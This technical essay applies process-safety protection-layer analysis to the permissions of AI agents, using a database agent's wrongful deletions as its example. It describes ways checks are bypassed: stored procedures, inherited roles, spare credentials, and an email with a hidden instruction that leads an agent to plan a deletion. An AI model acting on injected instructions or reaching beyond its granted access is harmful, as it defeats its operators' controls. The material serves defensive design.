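- The initiating event is "the agent sends a wrongful delete request that its credential authorises". This used to happen 2 times a year under full rights, and now it happens 0.02 times a year. The database accepts all of these requests, so the loss frequency is again 0.02 per year.

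Both calculations give one loss in fifty years. In the first, the narrow role leaves the initiating event frequency unchanged and works like a safeguard. In the second, it lowers that frequency, as inherently safer designs sometimes do.

The broad credential can also enter the calculation as an enabling condition if it makes the initiating event possible, as AIChE's *Overview of Conditional Modifiers* requires. It meets this requirement in tasks for which the agent properly holds the writing role, provided the initiating event is an authorised request. A role that someone assigned by mistake doesn't qualify, because the mistaken assignment is a failure. The credential also doesn't qualify if the initiating event is any delete request, authorised or not, because the agent can send one under any role.

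In the standard vocabulary, whether the database's refusal counts as a safeguard depends on which event the analyst picks as the initiating cause. AIChE's *LOPC Survey*, which covers how engineers analyse leaks, cites a definition of a safeguard as something that would probably interrupt the chain of events after an initiating cause or reduce the impact. The refusal meets this definition if the cause is any wrongful request, but not if the cause is an authorised one, because the database does not refuse authorised requests.

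Engineers disagree about what to count as an initiating cause, even for ordinary hardware. When AIChE asked whether they generally include a relief device that opens when it shouldn't, 34 of 77 respondents said no, 11 said always, and most of the others said it depended on where the released material went.

Even if the analyst picks the narrower event, a lower frequency doesn't make the role inherently safer. Hollnagel, in *Risk plus barriers = safety?*, separates eliminating hazards from preventing initiating events and from protecting against outcomes, and says that prevention and protection both use barriers. Sklet (2006), in *Safety barriers*, reports that for Hollnagel a barrier prevents if it works before the initiating event and protects if it works after. Choosing the narrower event would therefore change the database's refusal from protection to prevention, but the refusal would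 still be a barrier. Similarly, good maintenance makes a pump fail less often without changing the plant's design, and the advance description of the CCPS handbook lists enhanced maintenance as a way to prevent initiating events, in a separate category from inherent safety.

### The same argument for a relief valve

Defining the initiating event this narrowly would also make any protection layer look like inherently safer design. Suppose the pressure in a reactor rises past its limit 0.1 times a year and the relief valve fails one time in a hundred. An analyst could call the initiating event "unrelieved overpressure" and give it a frequency of 0.001 per year. The valve would then disappear from the list of layers, and fitting it would seem to have made the reactor inherently safer. The analyst could do the same with the shutdown and then with every other layer, until the initiating event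 was the rupture itself.

Sklet mentions a complaint that, under a broad enough definition, almost everything counts as a barrier. Similarly, if the initiating event is defined loosely enough, almost every measure would count as inherently safer design. Sklet addresses the complaint by distinguishing a barrier, which acts directly on the accident sequence, from the factors that influence how well it performs. In the agent's case, the database's check would be the barrier, and the company's policy on assigning roles would influence its performance.

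Bridges and colleagues write that LOPA uses rigid rules to standardise initiating events and layers, and that its simplified mathematics is valid if analysts follow those rules. AIChE requires an initiating event to be the smallest combination of failures sufficient to start the sequence. "Unrelieved overpressure" doesn't qualify, because overpressure starts the sequence without the valve's failure. The same reasoning favours the wider event when someone has given the agent the writing role by mistake, because an "authorised wrongful request" then combines the agent's error with that person's. When the task does need the writing role, the agent's request is the only error, and the two descriptions refer to the same event.

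An analyst who still prefers the narrower initiating event has already used the permission check to estimate that event's frequency. The analyst can't also count the check as a protection layer, because *SIL Allocation for Mitigation Safety Functions* (2025) requires a layer to be independent of the initiating event.

Sklet also describes a European project called ARAMIS, which sorted safety functions under four verbs. To *avoid* an event is to suppress all its potential causes by changing the design, for example by using a non-flammable product. To *prevent* it is to suppress or weaken some of its causes, for example by using a better grade of steel to reduce corrosion. To *control* is to limit a deviation from the normal situation, and ARAMIS puts pressure relief systems in this category. To *protect* is to shield the surroundings once the event has happened. A read-only role is closest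 to the relief system, because it keeps an agent's mistaken request from becoming a loss but doesn't suppress the mistakes themselves.

### What could separate a design from a safeguard

A defender of the inherent view needs a criterion that includes a removed pipe connection and excludes a relief valve. One candidate is whether the measure has to respond to a demand. A relief valve must open whenever the pressure gets too high, whereas a removed connection doesn't have to do anything when an operator makes a mistake. By this criterion the read-only role is a safeguard, because the database has to refuse each delete request. But the criterion would also exclude the strong pressure vessel that Ellis classifies as elimination, since its wall must hold every time the reaction runs away. In software it would exclude nearly everything, since even a server with no account for the agent must reject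 the agent's login attempts.

Another possible test is whether the measure works without sensing something and deciding what to do, which is roughly how Hendershot separates passive devices from active ones. The vessel wall and the mower deck would pass. The database would not, because it reads the command, looks up the role and accepts or refuses, much as a level switch reads a level and shuts a valve or leaves it open. A defender could reply that looking up a permission is simpler than measuring a level, because there is no instrument to calibrate. But a measure can pass this test and still leave the hazard in place, as the wall and the deck do.

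### Supposing that every check fails

The difference between phosgene and authority suggests a stricter test. In computing, a check *fails open* if it lets every request through when it breaks. Suppose every component that checks requests fails open at once. If the harm is still impossible, the design has removed something the accident needs. If the harm becomes possible, the design relies on a check, which is a safeguard. This test is a proposal, not an established rule of process safety. It gives the following results for four designs meant to stop the agent from deleting production records.

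- **A disconnected copy of the data.** The agent looks for slow queries in a copy on a machine with no connection to the production database. With every check open, it can destroy the copy but can't reach the real records. The design passes, as long as nobody loads the agent's version back into production. There must also be no route at all between the machines. A firewall that blocks a route is itself a check, so the test assumes that it has failed.
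- **No account at all.** The agent has no account on the production database, but it can reach the server over the network. If the login check fails open, the server lets the agent in, so the design fails. It would pass if the agent also had no tool that could contact the server.
- **A read-only role.** The agent has logged in, the records are there, and the database can still carry out a delete command. If the permission check fails open, the next delete request succeeds. The design fails.
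- **A broad token with a policy check.** The token authorises deletion, and a separate program inspects each request and blocks the harmful ones. If that program fails open, the deletion goes ahead, so this design fails too. It also has a weakness that the read-only role lacks, since a request that goes around the program still carries a token that the database will accept. An analyst would have to include every such route in the program's failure probability, as with the block valve beside a relief valve.

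The result for an agent without an account may seem harsh, since *The Hierarchy of Remediation* treats retiring an unused account as elimination. The answer differs again under Sklet's definition of a barrier, which covers only measures planned at least partly to reduce risk. An agent that has no account only because nobody needed to create one would face no barrier in Sklet's sense, even though the login check would stop it just as well.

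One of Hendershot's examples is a problem for the test. He counts keeping household hot water at no more than 125°F (about 52°C) as minimising, because it prevents burns. But a thermostat usually controls that temperature, and the water can get hotter if it fails, so an accepted inherent measure also seems to depend on a device. However, the thermostat has already limited the temperature before anyone turns on the tap. If it breaks at that moment, the water in the tank is still at 52°C. The permission check has to work when the request arrives, because the database can still delete the records, as it could under the old role.

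The test also doesn't rank the designs that fail it. A database may refuse forbidden deletions without any observed errors, while a policy program that has to recognise harmful requests may miss many. Noyan's argument is most convincing on this point. If the read-only role is the agent's only way into the database, it works equally well against a confused agent and a hostile one, because it doesn't depend on the agent's intent. But a relief valve also opens whatever raised the pressure, and engineers still count it as a safeguard and ask for evidence that it will open.

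## Whether a permission check meets the tests for a protection layer

If the database's permission check works like a relief valve, an analyst could list it as a protection layer and give it a failure probability. The analyst would have good reason to set that probability very low, because the check runs outside the language model, refuses specific operations and can log each refusal, and anyone can test it by sending a forbidden command.

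*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) tested two language models behind a rule-based monitor, with 156 attacks on each. Two attacks succeeded with one model and twelve with the other. All fourteen were in the same task, where the rules permitted the harmful action. An engineer can therefore state the monitor's guarantee as a set of permitted actions, without knowing how the model will behave. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes fixed permission rules on tool calls as "a genuine guarantee at the boundary" they govern.

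The permission check also does what engineers expect of an active layer, which Dowell (2018), in *Understanding IPL Boundaries*, sums up as "Detect, Decide, Deflect". It refuses a request after the agent has departed from its task, which is when a safeguard should act. Lay, Long and colleagues (2012), who worked for the US workplace safety regulator, distinguish safeguards from *controls* in *Are Your Credits Worthy?*. Controls keep a process within its normal range. They include normal operating procedures, training and maintenance programmes, and the paper complains that review teams often credit these as safeguards. A company's rule about who gets which role would be a control.

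### The seven attributes

Bridges and colleagues list seven attributes that a safeguard must have to count as an independent protection layer. Primatech's *Qualifying Safeguards as IPLs for LOPA*, a consultancy's technical note, explains the same list and points out that a safeguard may qualify in one scenario but not in another. In the scenario here, the agent on a read-only task sends the production database a command to delete customer records.

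The first test is whether the safeguard is *independent*. The permission check meets this test when the agent makes a mistake, because the mistake doesn't change the database's permissions. It would not meet it in a scenario that starts when an engineer gives the agent the wrong role, because that error also disables the check.

A second language model that reviewed the agent's requests would have more trouble meeting the independence test than a permission check would. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) discusses a caregiver robot whose safety layers tend to fail together because they share a language model. One layer relies on a separate model of the robot's motion, which makes it practical to estimate an upper limit on joint failures. A table of permissions has the same advantage because it is also separate from the language model.

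Two permission checks can still share a cause of failure. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* (2026), which draws on protection systems at the Large Hadron Collider, separates the probability that a common cause defeats both barriers, *q*cc, from their remaining failure probabilities, *q*₁ and *q*₂. The chance that both fail is then:

P(both fail) = *q*cc + (1 − *q*cc) × *q*₁ × *q*₂

As an invented example, suppose the tool server's scope check and the database's role check each fail one time in a hundred, and one engineer misconfigures both one time in a thousand. The probability that both checks fail is then about 0.0011, eleven times the 0.0001 you get by multiplying their individual failure rates. Primatech advises crediting only one of two safeguards that share a cause of failure.

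A *functional* safeguard can respond successfully to a specific abnormal condition. The read-only role does this for deletions but not for disclosures. *Trust Is Not a Score* describes another gap, which is that a call can be permitted even though the evidence behind it is out of date. If the agent properly holds the writing role and works from last month's list of expired accounts, the database will delete whatever is on the list.

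*Integrity* is the risk reduction one can reasonably expect from a layer, given its design and management. Analysts have no standard figure for a permission check. For comparison, a corrected page of the 2001 textbook, available from AIChE, gives a screening value of 0.1 for a basic process control system. The engineering consultancy Kenexis explains in a podcast that IEC 61511 also limits the risk reduction credited to a control system to a factor of ten. Database permissions are part of the system that runs the company's everyday business, so a cautious analyst might start at 0.1 as well.

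A *reliable* layer works as intended under stated conditions for a specified time. The permission check gives the same answer every time until someone changes the software or the permissions, but that answer may be wrong. *Boundary-State Control for Tool-Using Language-Model Agents* (2026) warns that a check can appear reliable while omitting a condition that matters. For example, many databases can store a procedure that runs with its owner's rights. If the read-only role may call a procedure that deletes old orders, the database will refuse the agent's direct delete commands but still let it delete orders through the procedure.

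The company must also keep the layer *validated, maintained and audited*. A permission check is easy to test, but it is also easy to choose a test that would miss a failure. Lay and colleagues describe a chlorine unloading station where operators pushed the button for the emergency valves every day without verifying that the valves closed. Corrosion had built up inside them, and they stayed open when a hose failed. A script that confirms every week that the database role is still labelled "read-only" would have the same flaw. A better test would connect by the same route as the agent, try to delete a dummy record from the production database and confirm that the record is still there.

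Logs partly help with auditing. Bridges and colleagues count any challenge to the last layer or two as a near miss, and a database can record every refusal automatically. But if the check wrongly allows a deletion, the log entry looks like that of any authorised deletion. To estimate the check's failure probability, someone has to review whether the agent's tasks called for the accepted deletions.

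*Access security* means restricting who can change the safeguard, by accident or on purpose. The database passes if the agent's role can't alter roles and only a few administrators can. *Management of change* is a formal process for reviewing and approving modifications before anyone makes them. This may be the hardest attribute to maintain, because an administrator can change a role with one command, whereas removing a relief valve from a plant takes a crew and leaves a visible gap.

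The check can therefore have all seven attributes in this scenario, but most of them depend on how the company manages it.

### Everything that can defeat the check

Engineers call all the equipment and human actions that a layer needs in order to work its *boundary*. Dowell gives this formula for a relief valve:

PFD of the layer = PFD of the valve + PFD from human error + PFD of other devices in the path

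In the company studies behind the handbook's figure of 0.1, the relief valves themselves had failure probabilities of 0.001 to 0.02, and a closed block valve was often the larger problem. Lay and colleagues report that failures to keep relief valves available, for example because of closed block valves, were among the most cited violations in a US refinery inspection programme.

For the database agent, the relief valve corresponds to the software that compares a command with a role. The rest of the boundary includes the engineer who assigns the role, any other credential the agent can reach and anyone who can widen its permissions. With invented figures, the failure probability might be:

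- The software accepts a command that the role forbids: 0.00001.
- The agent has the writing role by mistake, or nobody withdrew it after an earlier task: 0.01.
- The agent finds and uses another credential: 0.02.
- Someone sees the refusal and grants wider permissions: 0.005.

The sum is about 0.035, and nearly all of it comes from failures outside the software. Adding the figures overstates the total if two failures can happen at once, but the difference is negligible here. LOPA uses powers of ten, so an analyst would round 0.035 to 0.1.

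Even a very strong guarantee about the software would hardly change this result. According to *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), Amazon's policy language Cedar has a formally verified evaluation algorithm. The proof is valuable, but it doesn't cover the chance that someone wrote the wrong policy. Dowell objects to a similar omission in calculations for automatic shutdowns, which often include the sensor, logic unit and valve but ignore the risk of someone leaving the system in bypass. In his experience, very few shutdowns rated at safety integrity level 2 or 3 provide more than level 1 protection.

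The boundary may also extend to other agents. *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (2026) studies how the permissions a company gives to several agents can combine. If the database agent can ask a colleague's agent to delete records, the calculation should also include the second agent's role.

Some of these failures start with a credential that is too narrow for the work. An engineer whose legitimate jobs keep failing has a good reason to widen the role, and may not narrow it again. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends measuring false denials as well as prevented attacks. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* recommends a fixed budget and rate limit for approval requests, which would stop an agent from repeating a request until someone agrees.

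A plant can claim a better figure than 0.1 for its relief valve if it proves through an independent audit that crews leave block valves closed less than 0.5 per cent of the time. It can also install switches that prevent startup unless the block valves are open. *A Deterministic Control Plane for LLM Coding Agents* (2026) describes a comparable interlock. Each agent has a permission tier with a list of allowed tools, and the installer rejects any agent whose configuration breaks the rules, so it never runs. Agents in the read-only tier also cannot use the command shell, which would remove one route to a password in a backup script.

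Dowell adds that crews must cross-check a block valve as soon as they have moved it, rather than waiting for the next audit. For the agent, this means confirming, at the end of each task that needed the writing role, that it no longer has that role.

### A share of tasks is not a failure probability

Suppose the agent has the read-only role for 90 per cent of its tasks and the writing role for the rest. During the writing tasks, the database accepts deletions because the role permits them, so the check provides no protection even though it is working correctly. An analyst who entered a failure probability of 0.1 would be confusing the share of tasks that allow deletions with the rate at which the check fails.

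Engineers who design fire and gas detectors call this a problem of *coverage*. A detector may be in perfect working order and still miss a leak because the gas never reaches it. ISA (2018), a technical report from the International Society of Automation, cites an analysis of eight years of hydrocarbon releases in which the effective detection rate was about 60 per cent. The share of accidents that gets past a safeguard depends on both quantities:

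share that gets past = 1 − coverage × (1 − PFD)

With 60 per cent detector coverage and a failure probability of 0.001, about 40 per cent of leaks get past. Better hardware can't reduce that share much, because the detectors never sense most of those leaks. Even a device that never fails reduces risk by less than a factor of ten if coverage is below 90 per cent.

Coverage in this formula is a share of dangerous events, not of working time. Using 90 per cent, the share of tasks, would be right only if wrongful deletions were equally likely in every task, and they probably aren't. An agent told to delete expired records has more chances to delete the wrong ones than an agent looking for slow queries. Suppose an agent sends ten wrongful delete requests a year, two during read-only tasks and eight during writing tasks. Multiplying ten by 0.1 gives one loss a year, but the writing tasks alone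 would cause eight.

Bridges and colleagues describe a similar mistake with an electrically heated water pipe in Houston. The heating loses power once a year, and freezing weather lasts about a week, or 0.02 of the year. Multiplying the two gives a frozen pipe once in fifty years. But the factor of 0.02 is wrong, because freezing weather causes some of the power failures.

The analysis therefore needs two scenarios for the database agent. If the agent wrongly tries to delete records during a read-only task, the permission check can count as a layer with its own failure probability. If this happens during a writing task, the check gets no credit, and the company needs another protection, such as a limit on how many records one command can delete.

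### When demands outnumber tests

The database checks every command the agent sends, perhaps thousands a day. Most only read records and couldn't damage them even if the check failed, so they don't count as demands in LOPA. But an agent that often attempts forbidden deletions could still place demands on the check far more often than anyone tests it, and LOPA's usual multiplication then gives the wrong answer.

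The reason is easiest to see with equipment that breaks and stays broken until someone tests it. If a layer fails λ times a year and someone tests it every *T* years, it will have been broken for half an interval on average when the test finds the fault. Its failure probability is therefore about λ*T*/2. With *D* demands a year, the usual calculation gives:

accident frequency = *D* × λ*T*/2

When demands come twice as often as tests (*D* = 2/*T*), the predicted accident rate equals the layer's failure rate, λ. With more demands, the formula gives more accidents than the layer has failures. King's *SIL Determination and High Demand Mode* gives the example of a shutdown that fails once in 25 years, is tested every year and faces 100 demands a year. The usual formula gives two accidents a year, which is impossible if each failure causes one accident and the plant then repairs the shutdown.

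Bridges and colleagues therefore treat a layer as being in *high demand* when demands on it are more than twice as frequent as tests. In their example, the first layer has a failure probability of 0.01, a yearly test and ten demands a year. The usual method multiplies the demand frequency by the failure probability, which gives 0.1 accidents a year. They instead replace the initiating event frequency with the layer's own failure rate, 2 × 0.01 ÷ 1 year = 0.02 a year. King explains that the analyst should also count only the safeguards that act after this layer has failed.

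Suppose the database agent attempts 50 forbidden deletions a year during read-only tasks. Once in fifty years, someone widens its role by mistake, and the error lasts until the yearly audit. The check's failure probability is then 0.01. The usual product gives 0.5 losses a year, but the high-demand calculation gives 0.02, because it treats the mistaken change to the role as the initiating event. The analyst must therefore remove the check from the list of layers to avoid crediting it twice.

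The high-demand rule doesn't suit every check. It assumes that failures last, as a wrong role does. If a program that looks for harmful requests misses one in a hundred at random, 50 attempts a year do cause 0.5 losses a year. The rule also assumes that someone notices the first accident and fixes the fault. A burst vessel is obvious, but an agent with the wrong role could delete records for weeks before a customer complains.

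Standards have also moved away from comparing the demand rate with the test frequency. Lundteigen, Håbrekke and Lee (2025), in *Whitepaper on the topic of how to manage safety instrumented functions*, trace this comparison to a 1998 standard and call it outdated. IEC 61511 now defines high demand as more than one demand a year, although it still allows analysts to use a failure probability above that rate. Lundteigen and colleagues suggest counting successful responses to demands as tests. A database that logs its refusals would record many such tests in normal use, but a refusal doesn't show that the role will still be correct the next day.

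### When the credit is defensible

An analyst can justify crediting the permission check as a protection layer if they count the initiating event before the check acts. That event has to be a wrongful delete request, whether or not the agent's credential authorises it.

Every such request must also go through the check. Security engineers use the term *reference monitor* for a component that mediates every action on a protected resource. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) traces the requirement to check access at the point of use back to Saltzer and Schroeder. If some requests can take another route, the analyst must include that route in the failure probability, as in the sum above.

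Finally, the analyst must not credit the restriction anywhere else in the scenario. They can't also lower the initiating event frequency because the agent has fewer permissions, or multiply by the share of tasks that use the writing role.

The database agent can meet these conditions during read-only tasks. With two wrongful requests a year and a test every month, demands are well below twice the test frequency, so the yearly loss rate can be calculated as usual, by multiplying the number of wrongful requests by the failure probability. A failure probability of 0.035, rounded to 0.1, gives 0.2 losses a year, or one in five years. Perfect database software would leave this figure unchanged. Removing every other credential from the agent's reach would lower the failure probability to 0.015, which rounds to 0.01 and gives one loss in fifty years. Rounding exaggerates this improvement, because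 the unrounded risk falls by only a little more than half.

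## Read-only roles, OAuth scopes, short-lived tokens and brokered credentials compared

The calculation for the database agent has so far covered only a read-only role and the risk of deletion. A company can also narrow an agent's access with OAuth scopes, tokens that expire after a few minutes, or a broker that uses the secret on the agent's behalf. A role or scope limits which operations the agent may carry out, an expiry time limits how long it may do so, and a broker limits who can copy the secret. An analyst must enter these limits at different points in a LOPA, and each leaves some accidents as likely as before.

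### Read-only database roles

An administrator creates a read-only role and grants it the right to read certain tables. The tool server then logs in under that role. For each command, the database compares the table permissions the command needs with all those the role has, and refuses the command if any are missing.

A read-only role can have permissions that don't appear in its own definition. In many databases, a role can inherit rights from another role it belongs to, and it also has any rights granted to all users. An engineer might give a role only read access and then add it to a "maintenance" group that can delete data. The role may also be able to change data by calling stored procedures that run with their owner's rights. Before relying on the role to prevent writes, the engineer should therefore list its direct, inherited and public permissions, along with every procedure it can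 call.

An analyst still needs that list when a permission is labelled "read-only". In *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, Xu (2026) analysed the tables in which Google and Microsoft publish what each of their permissions allows. Google's "cloud-platform.read-only" permission covers 565 methods, or operations that a program can call, and Xu counts 61 of them as changing something. The count relies mostly on the type of web request each method uses, so some of the 61 may be harmless, but an analyst would have to check them before assuming that an agent with this permission can't change anything.

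For read-only tasks, a company could remove the deletion scenario from its worksheet, but only if it assumes that the database's permission check never fails. If it keeps the scenario, as with the strong vessel, it also has a written reason to test that check.

The role does not count as protection in the disclosure scenario, so the engineer also has to restrict what the agent can read. Finding slow queries mostly requires the database's own performance statistics, so the role may not need access to customer records for that task. If the agent does need them, a view that hides names and addresses would make a disclosure less harmful and may move the scenario to a lower severity category. Neither change would prevent the agent from slowing the database down with a very large query, which also requires only read access.

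### OAuth scopes cover the operation but not its details

Suppose the company also lets the agent refund customers from the company's bank account, using a token whose scope covers payments. When the agent orders a refund, it sends the amount, the recipient and the token. The bank checks the token and its scope, then pays without checking whether the amount or the recipient is right.

*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) argues that OAuth scopes have a structural flaw. It divides an operation into an *operator*, such as "transfer", and its *operands*, such as 100 dollars and Bob. A scope covers only the operator, so a user who wants the agent to send Bob 100 dollars has to let it transfer any amount to anyone, any number of times, while the token is valid.

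They argue that more detailed scopes wouldn't solve the problem. A bank would need one for every combination of recipient and amount, and some amounts aren't known when the user grants permission. An agent told to pay a quarter of a credit card balance, for example, learns the amount only after it asks the card company. Rich Authorization Requests, a proposed extension of OAuth, lets a scope carry specific values, but each payment would then need its own authorisation. Users who have to confirm many calls tend to switch on automatic approval.

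The software around the agent may not check the details either. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) criticises common agent frameworks because their default settings treat giving an agent a tool as authorising what it does with the tool.

A payment token works like the read-only role for anything outside its scope, such as closing the account, and the analyst can count the bank's refusal as a protection layer. But the scope check is not a protection layer against wrong payments, because the token allows payments. If the agent orders three wrong refunds a year, the bank pays all three, even though the check works correctly each time. An analyst who gave the check a failure probability of 0.01 in this scenario would report a risk a hundred times too low.

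A spending limit of 500 dollars per payment instead reduces the consequence, by capping the worst single payment. Sharma and colleagues point out that a limit doesn't replace authorisation, since a user who asks an agent to pay 100 dollars hasn't agreed to 499. A per-payment limit also doesn't cap the total. Ten wrong payments of 499 dollars come to 4,990, so the company needs a daily limit as well before it can use a milder severity category. Limiting a scope to one account or code repository also reduces the consequence.

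### Checking a payment against the task

Sharma and colleagues propose an alternative, PAuth, in which the user's written request serves as the authorisation. In their main example, the user asks an agent to look up a Citi credit card balance and, if it is over $1,000, pay a quarter of it from a Chase bank account.

1. The user signs the text of the request, so the agent can't change it, and both companies receive a copy.
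2. Each company's own language model translates the request into a short program. Ordinary software then derives from the program which calls the company should expect. Chase should expect one transfer to Citi, for a quarter of the Citi balance, and only if that balance is over 1,000 dollars. Sharma and colleagues call this expectation a *natural-language slice*.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. Citi returns 1,200 dollars in a signed *envelope*, a record of the number and where it came from.
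4. The agent orders the payment and attaches the envelope. Chase verifies Citi's signature, calculates 1,200 ÷ 4 = 300, and pays if the agent has asked for exactly 300 dollars to go to Citi.

If an attacker's text leads the agent to request 301 dollars, or to pay someone called John, Chase asks the user before acting.

The researchers tested PAuth on 100 tasks, most of them adapted from an existing test of agent security, and on 634 calls that departed from those tasks in ways such as altered amounts and recipients, unneeded tools and skipped conditions. PAuth blocked all 634 calls. It let 71 of the 100 tasks run as originally worded without asking the user. The other 29 left out details or referred to files the agent had to read first. One told the agent to update a rent payment without giving the new rent. Once the researchers filled in such details, all 100 tasks ran without a question.

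As explained earlier, 300 demands without a failure show that a failure probability is below 0.01, so 634 would show that it is below about 0.005. This holds only if the test demands resemble real ones, and the researchers constructed these calls from tasks they already knew. They also assumed that the user reads every request carefully before signing it and that the companies' language models translate it correctly.

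"Blocked" in this study also includes cases where the company asks the user. If the user approves one wrong payment in ten, the layer's failure probability is about 0.1, however good the software is. The 93 per cent approval rate that Parkinson and colleagues cite doesn't show how often users approve wrong payments, because most of those prompts were presumably for legitimate actions.

Despite these reservations, PAuth could make the bank's check a protection layer in the wrong-payment scenario, which an ordinary scope can't do. The check wouldn't count as a protection layer if the user's own request named the wrong recipient.

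### Choosing the smallest set of scopes

Most services still use ordinary scopes, so someone has to decide which ones an agent gets. Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, automate the choice. Their system takes from each service's documentation which scopes authorise each method. If one scope covers all of another's methods and more, it ranks above the other. When the agent submits a plan, the system solves a small optimisation problem:

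minimise Σ cost(*v*) × *x*(*v*), so that the selected scopes authorise every call in the plan

Here *x*(*v*) is 1 if the system selects scope *v* and 0 if it doesn't, and cost(*v*) is the number of methods that the scope authorises.

Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately can grant more access than choosing scopes for all the calls together. Suppose scopes A and C both authorise the first call, and B and C both authorise the second. A and B cover three methods each, and C covers four. Choosing call by call gives A and B, which adds up to six methods, although C alone would authorise both calls with four. Overlaps like this are common. In Google Calendar, 24 of the 37 methods can be authorised in more than one way.

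If the plan needs scopes that the user hasn't granted, MiniScope asks for them. It then gives the agent a token for the session. A checker compares each call with the granted scopes and, if they cover it, replaces the token with the user's real credential. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks for a reply to an email that contains a hidden instruction to delete it afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, which now needs wider access, so the user sees an unexpected request and can refuse. Zhu and colleagues say their system doesn't protect against attacks that stay within the granted scopes, for example by changing a call's arguments.

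They also found that six connectors for ChatGPT and Claude requested broader scopes than they needed. OpenAI advertised ChatGPT's Gmail connector as read-only, but the connector requested permission to modify and delete emails. Its scopes covered 50 methods, though it needed only 32.

MiniScope returns one set of permissions, but Xu shows that a task may have no single smallest set. Xu calls a set *sufficient* if it authorises every operation in the task, and *minimal* if no other sufficient set authorises only some of the same operations. Two minimal sets are *incomparable* when each authorises something the other doesn't. Xu found incomparable minimal sets for 30 to 33 per cent of tasks in Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's online services, and for 3 per cent of similar Google tasks. Xu generated the tasks from the companies' own tables, so the figures don't show how often this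 happens with working agents.

One such task is reading the metadata of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse. Two permissions are minimal for it:

- "bigquery" authorises 286 methods across 10 services, and 144 of them change something.
- "cloud-platform.read-only" authorises 565 methods across 27 services, and 61 of them change something.

MiniScope's default measure is the number of methods, and by that measure "bigquery" is smaller than the read-only permission. A company mainly worried about deletion might prefer the read-only permission. If the methods are weighted, which permission scores lower depends on the weights. If a change counts three times as much as a read, as in the weights Parkinson and colleagues propose, "bigquery" scores 574 and the read-only permission 687. If a change counts five times as much, "bigquery" scores 862 and the read-only permission, now the lower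 of the two, scores 809.

Permissions with the same official rating can also differ greatly in how much access they give. An application that needs to list and create a certain type of access grant in Microsoft Graph can use a permission that reaches 355 endpoints (addresses a program can call) or one that reaches 11. Microsoft gives both its highest privilege level. The broader permission still counts as minimal because the narrower one covers something the broader one doesn't.

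Language models seem better at avoiding excess permissions than at choosing well among minimal permission sets. Xu had six models choose between minimal and larger sets, and they picked a minimal one in 99 per cent of 1,708 decisions. But in 22 per cent of decisions, another option was at least as good as the one chosen on all four risk measures and better on at least one.

An analyst therefore can't give a fixed credit for "least privilege". The worksheet needs more scenarios in which the agent alters data if the company grants "bigquery", and more in which the agent discloses data from other services if it grants the read-only permission. The company has to compare the two lists and choose which accidents it would rather guard against by other means.

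### Tokens that expire

An agent with *standing access* always has permission to write. Under *just-in-time access*, it starts each task without that permission and requests it when needed from an issuing service, which checks the request against the company's policy and may ask a person. The service then issues a token that expires after, for example, 15 minutes. Security engineers call this approach *zero standing privilege*, and *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) follows it by denying agents permanent write credentials. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* goes further, arguing for a separate decision on each action.

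If the database agent performs 200 writing tasks a year, it has a valid write token for 50 of the year's 8,760 hours, or about 0.6 per cent. This share is easy to misuse as an enabling condition that multiplies the accident frequency by 0.006. Process engineers call such a factor *time at risk*. Bridges and colleagues reviewed about 200 scenarios for one large client and concluded that the client had misused it essentially every time.

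Their example is a batch reaction that takes eight hours and can run out of control only if cooling fails during a critical period of two hours. As an illustration, say the plant runs 500 batches a year and its cooling fails once in ten years. The critical periods add up to 1,000 hours, or 11 per cent of the year, so an analyst might calculate:

0.1 × 0.11 = 0.011 runaway reactions per year

Bridges and colleagues warn against using this equation because it ignores failures that begin in the safe hours. Like the shutoff valve that stuck in June, a cooling failure that nobody notices will last into the critical period. Unless operators check beforehand, nearly every cooling failure can cause a runaway, and the frequency is close to 0.1 per year, nine times the calculated figure.

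The agent's false belief about which database is live is a hidden fault of the same kind. But the agent also receives write access exactly when it is about to do the risky work, a problem the reactor doesn't have because its cooling fails at times unrelated to the reaction.

In the earlier example, the agent sent ten wrongful delete requests a year, eight of them during writing tasks. The agent has a valid token during those tasks, so the database accepts all eight requests. Even if it refuses the other two, there are eight losses a year. Multiplying ten by 0.0057, the unrounded share of the year, gives only 0.057 losses a year, or one in about 17 years, which is too low by a factor of 140.

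Bridges and colleagues have a simple rule for scenarios that start with a human error, which is to use the probability of the error itself and leave out the time factor. The same approach works for an agent that repeats a task, if the analyst multiplies by the number of repetitions:

200 writing tasks × 0.04 wrongful requests per task = 8 per year

The token's lifetime doesn't appear in this calculation. Cutting it from 15 minutes to five would still leave eight losses a year, unless the token expired before the agent finished. Even then, the agent would probably request another.

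The reactor's operators can use a time-at-risk factor if they confirm that the cooling works before each critical period and don't start if it has failed. Similarly, before issuing a write token, the issuing service could confirm which database the agent is connected to and how many records the agent plans to delete. This could reduce losses, but the credit would belong to the check, which needs its own failure probability, not to the token's short lifetime.

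#### When a short lifetime does help

Tokens can also be stolen, and most OAuth tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work for anyone who has a copy. According to *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (2026), tokens that expire automatically reduce the period of exposure. If an attacker breaks into a log server once, at a random moment, and copies every token there, the chance that one of them is a write token that still works is about 0.6 per cent. The same factor was misleading for the agent's own mistakes, but it is reasonable here because the attacker's timing doesn't depend on the agent's tasks.

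An attacker who stays on the server unnoticed and reads each new token as it arrives will get a working one at the next writing task. The factor is then close to 1, for much the same reason as with the unnoticed cooling failure.

Short-lived tokens also reduce the chance that an agent still has the write role because nobody withdrew it after an earlier task. The permission check's failure probability included that chance, so the analyst can lower that part of the estimate.

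#### When permission changes before the token expires

A token can go out of date before it expires. In *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) collected 17 security advisories from three agent products, all for flaws that have since been fixed. In five cases, an approval remained in force after the facts behind it had changed, for example because someone had rewritten the approved script. In the other twelve, the facts hadn't changed, but the approval didn't cover what the agent did.

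Santos-Grueiro's remedy is a grant that expires, works only once and allows one exact change, such as setting the status of ticket 42. The service uses up the grant and makes the change in one step, so the approval can't lapse between the check and the change.

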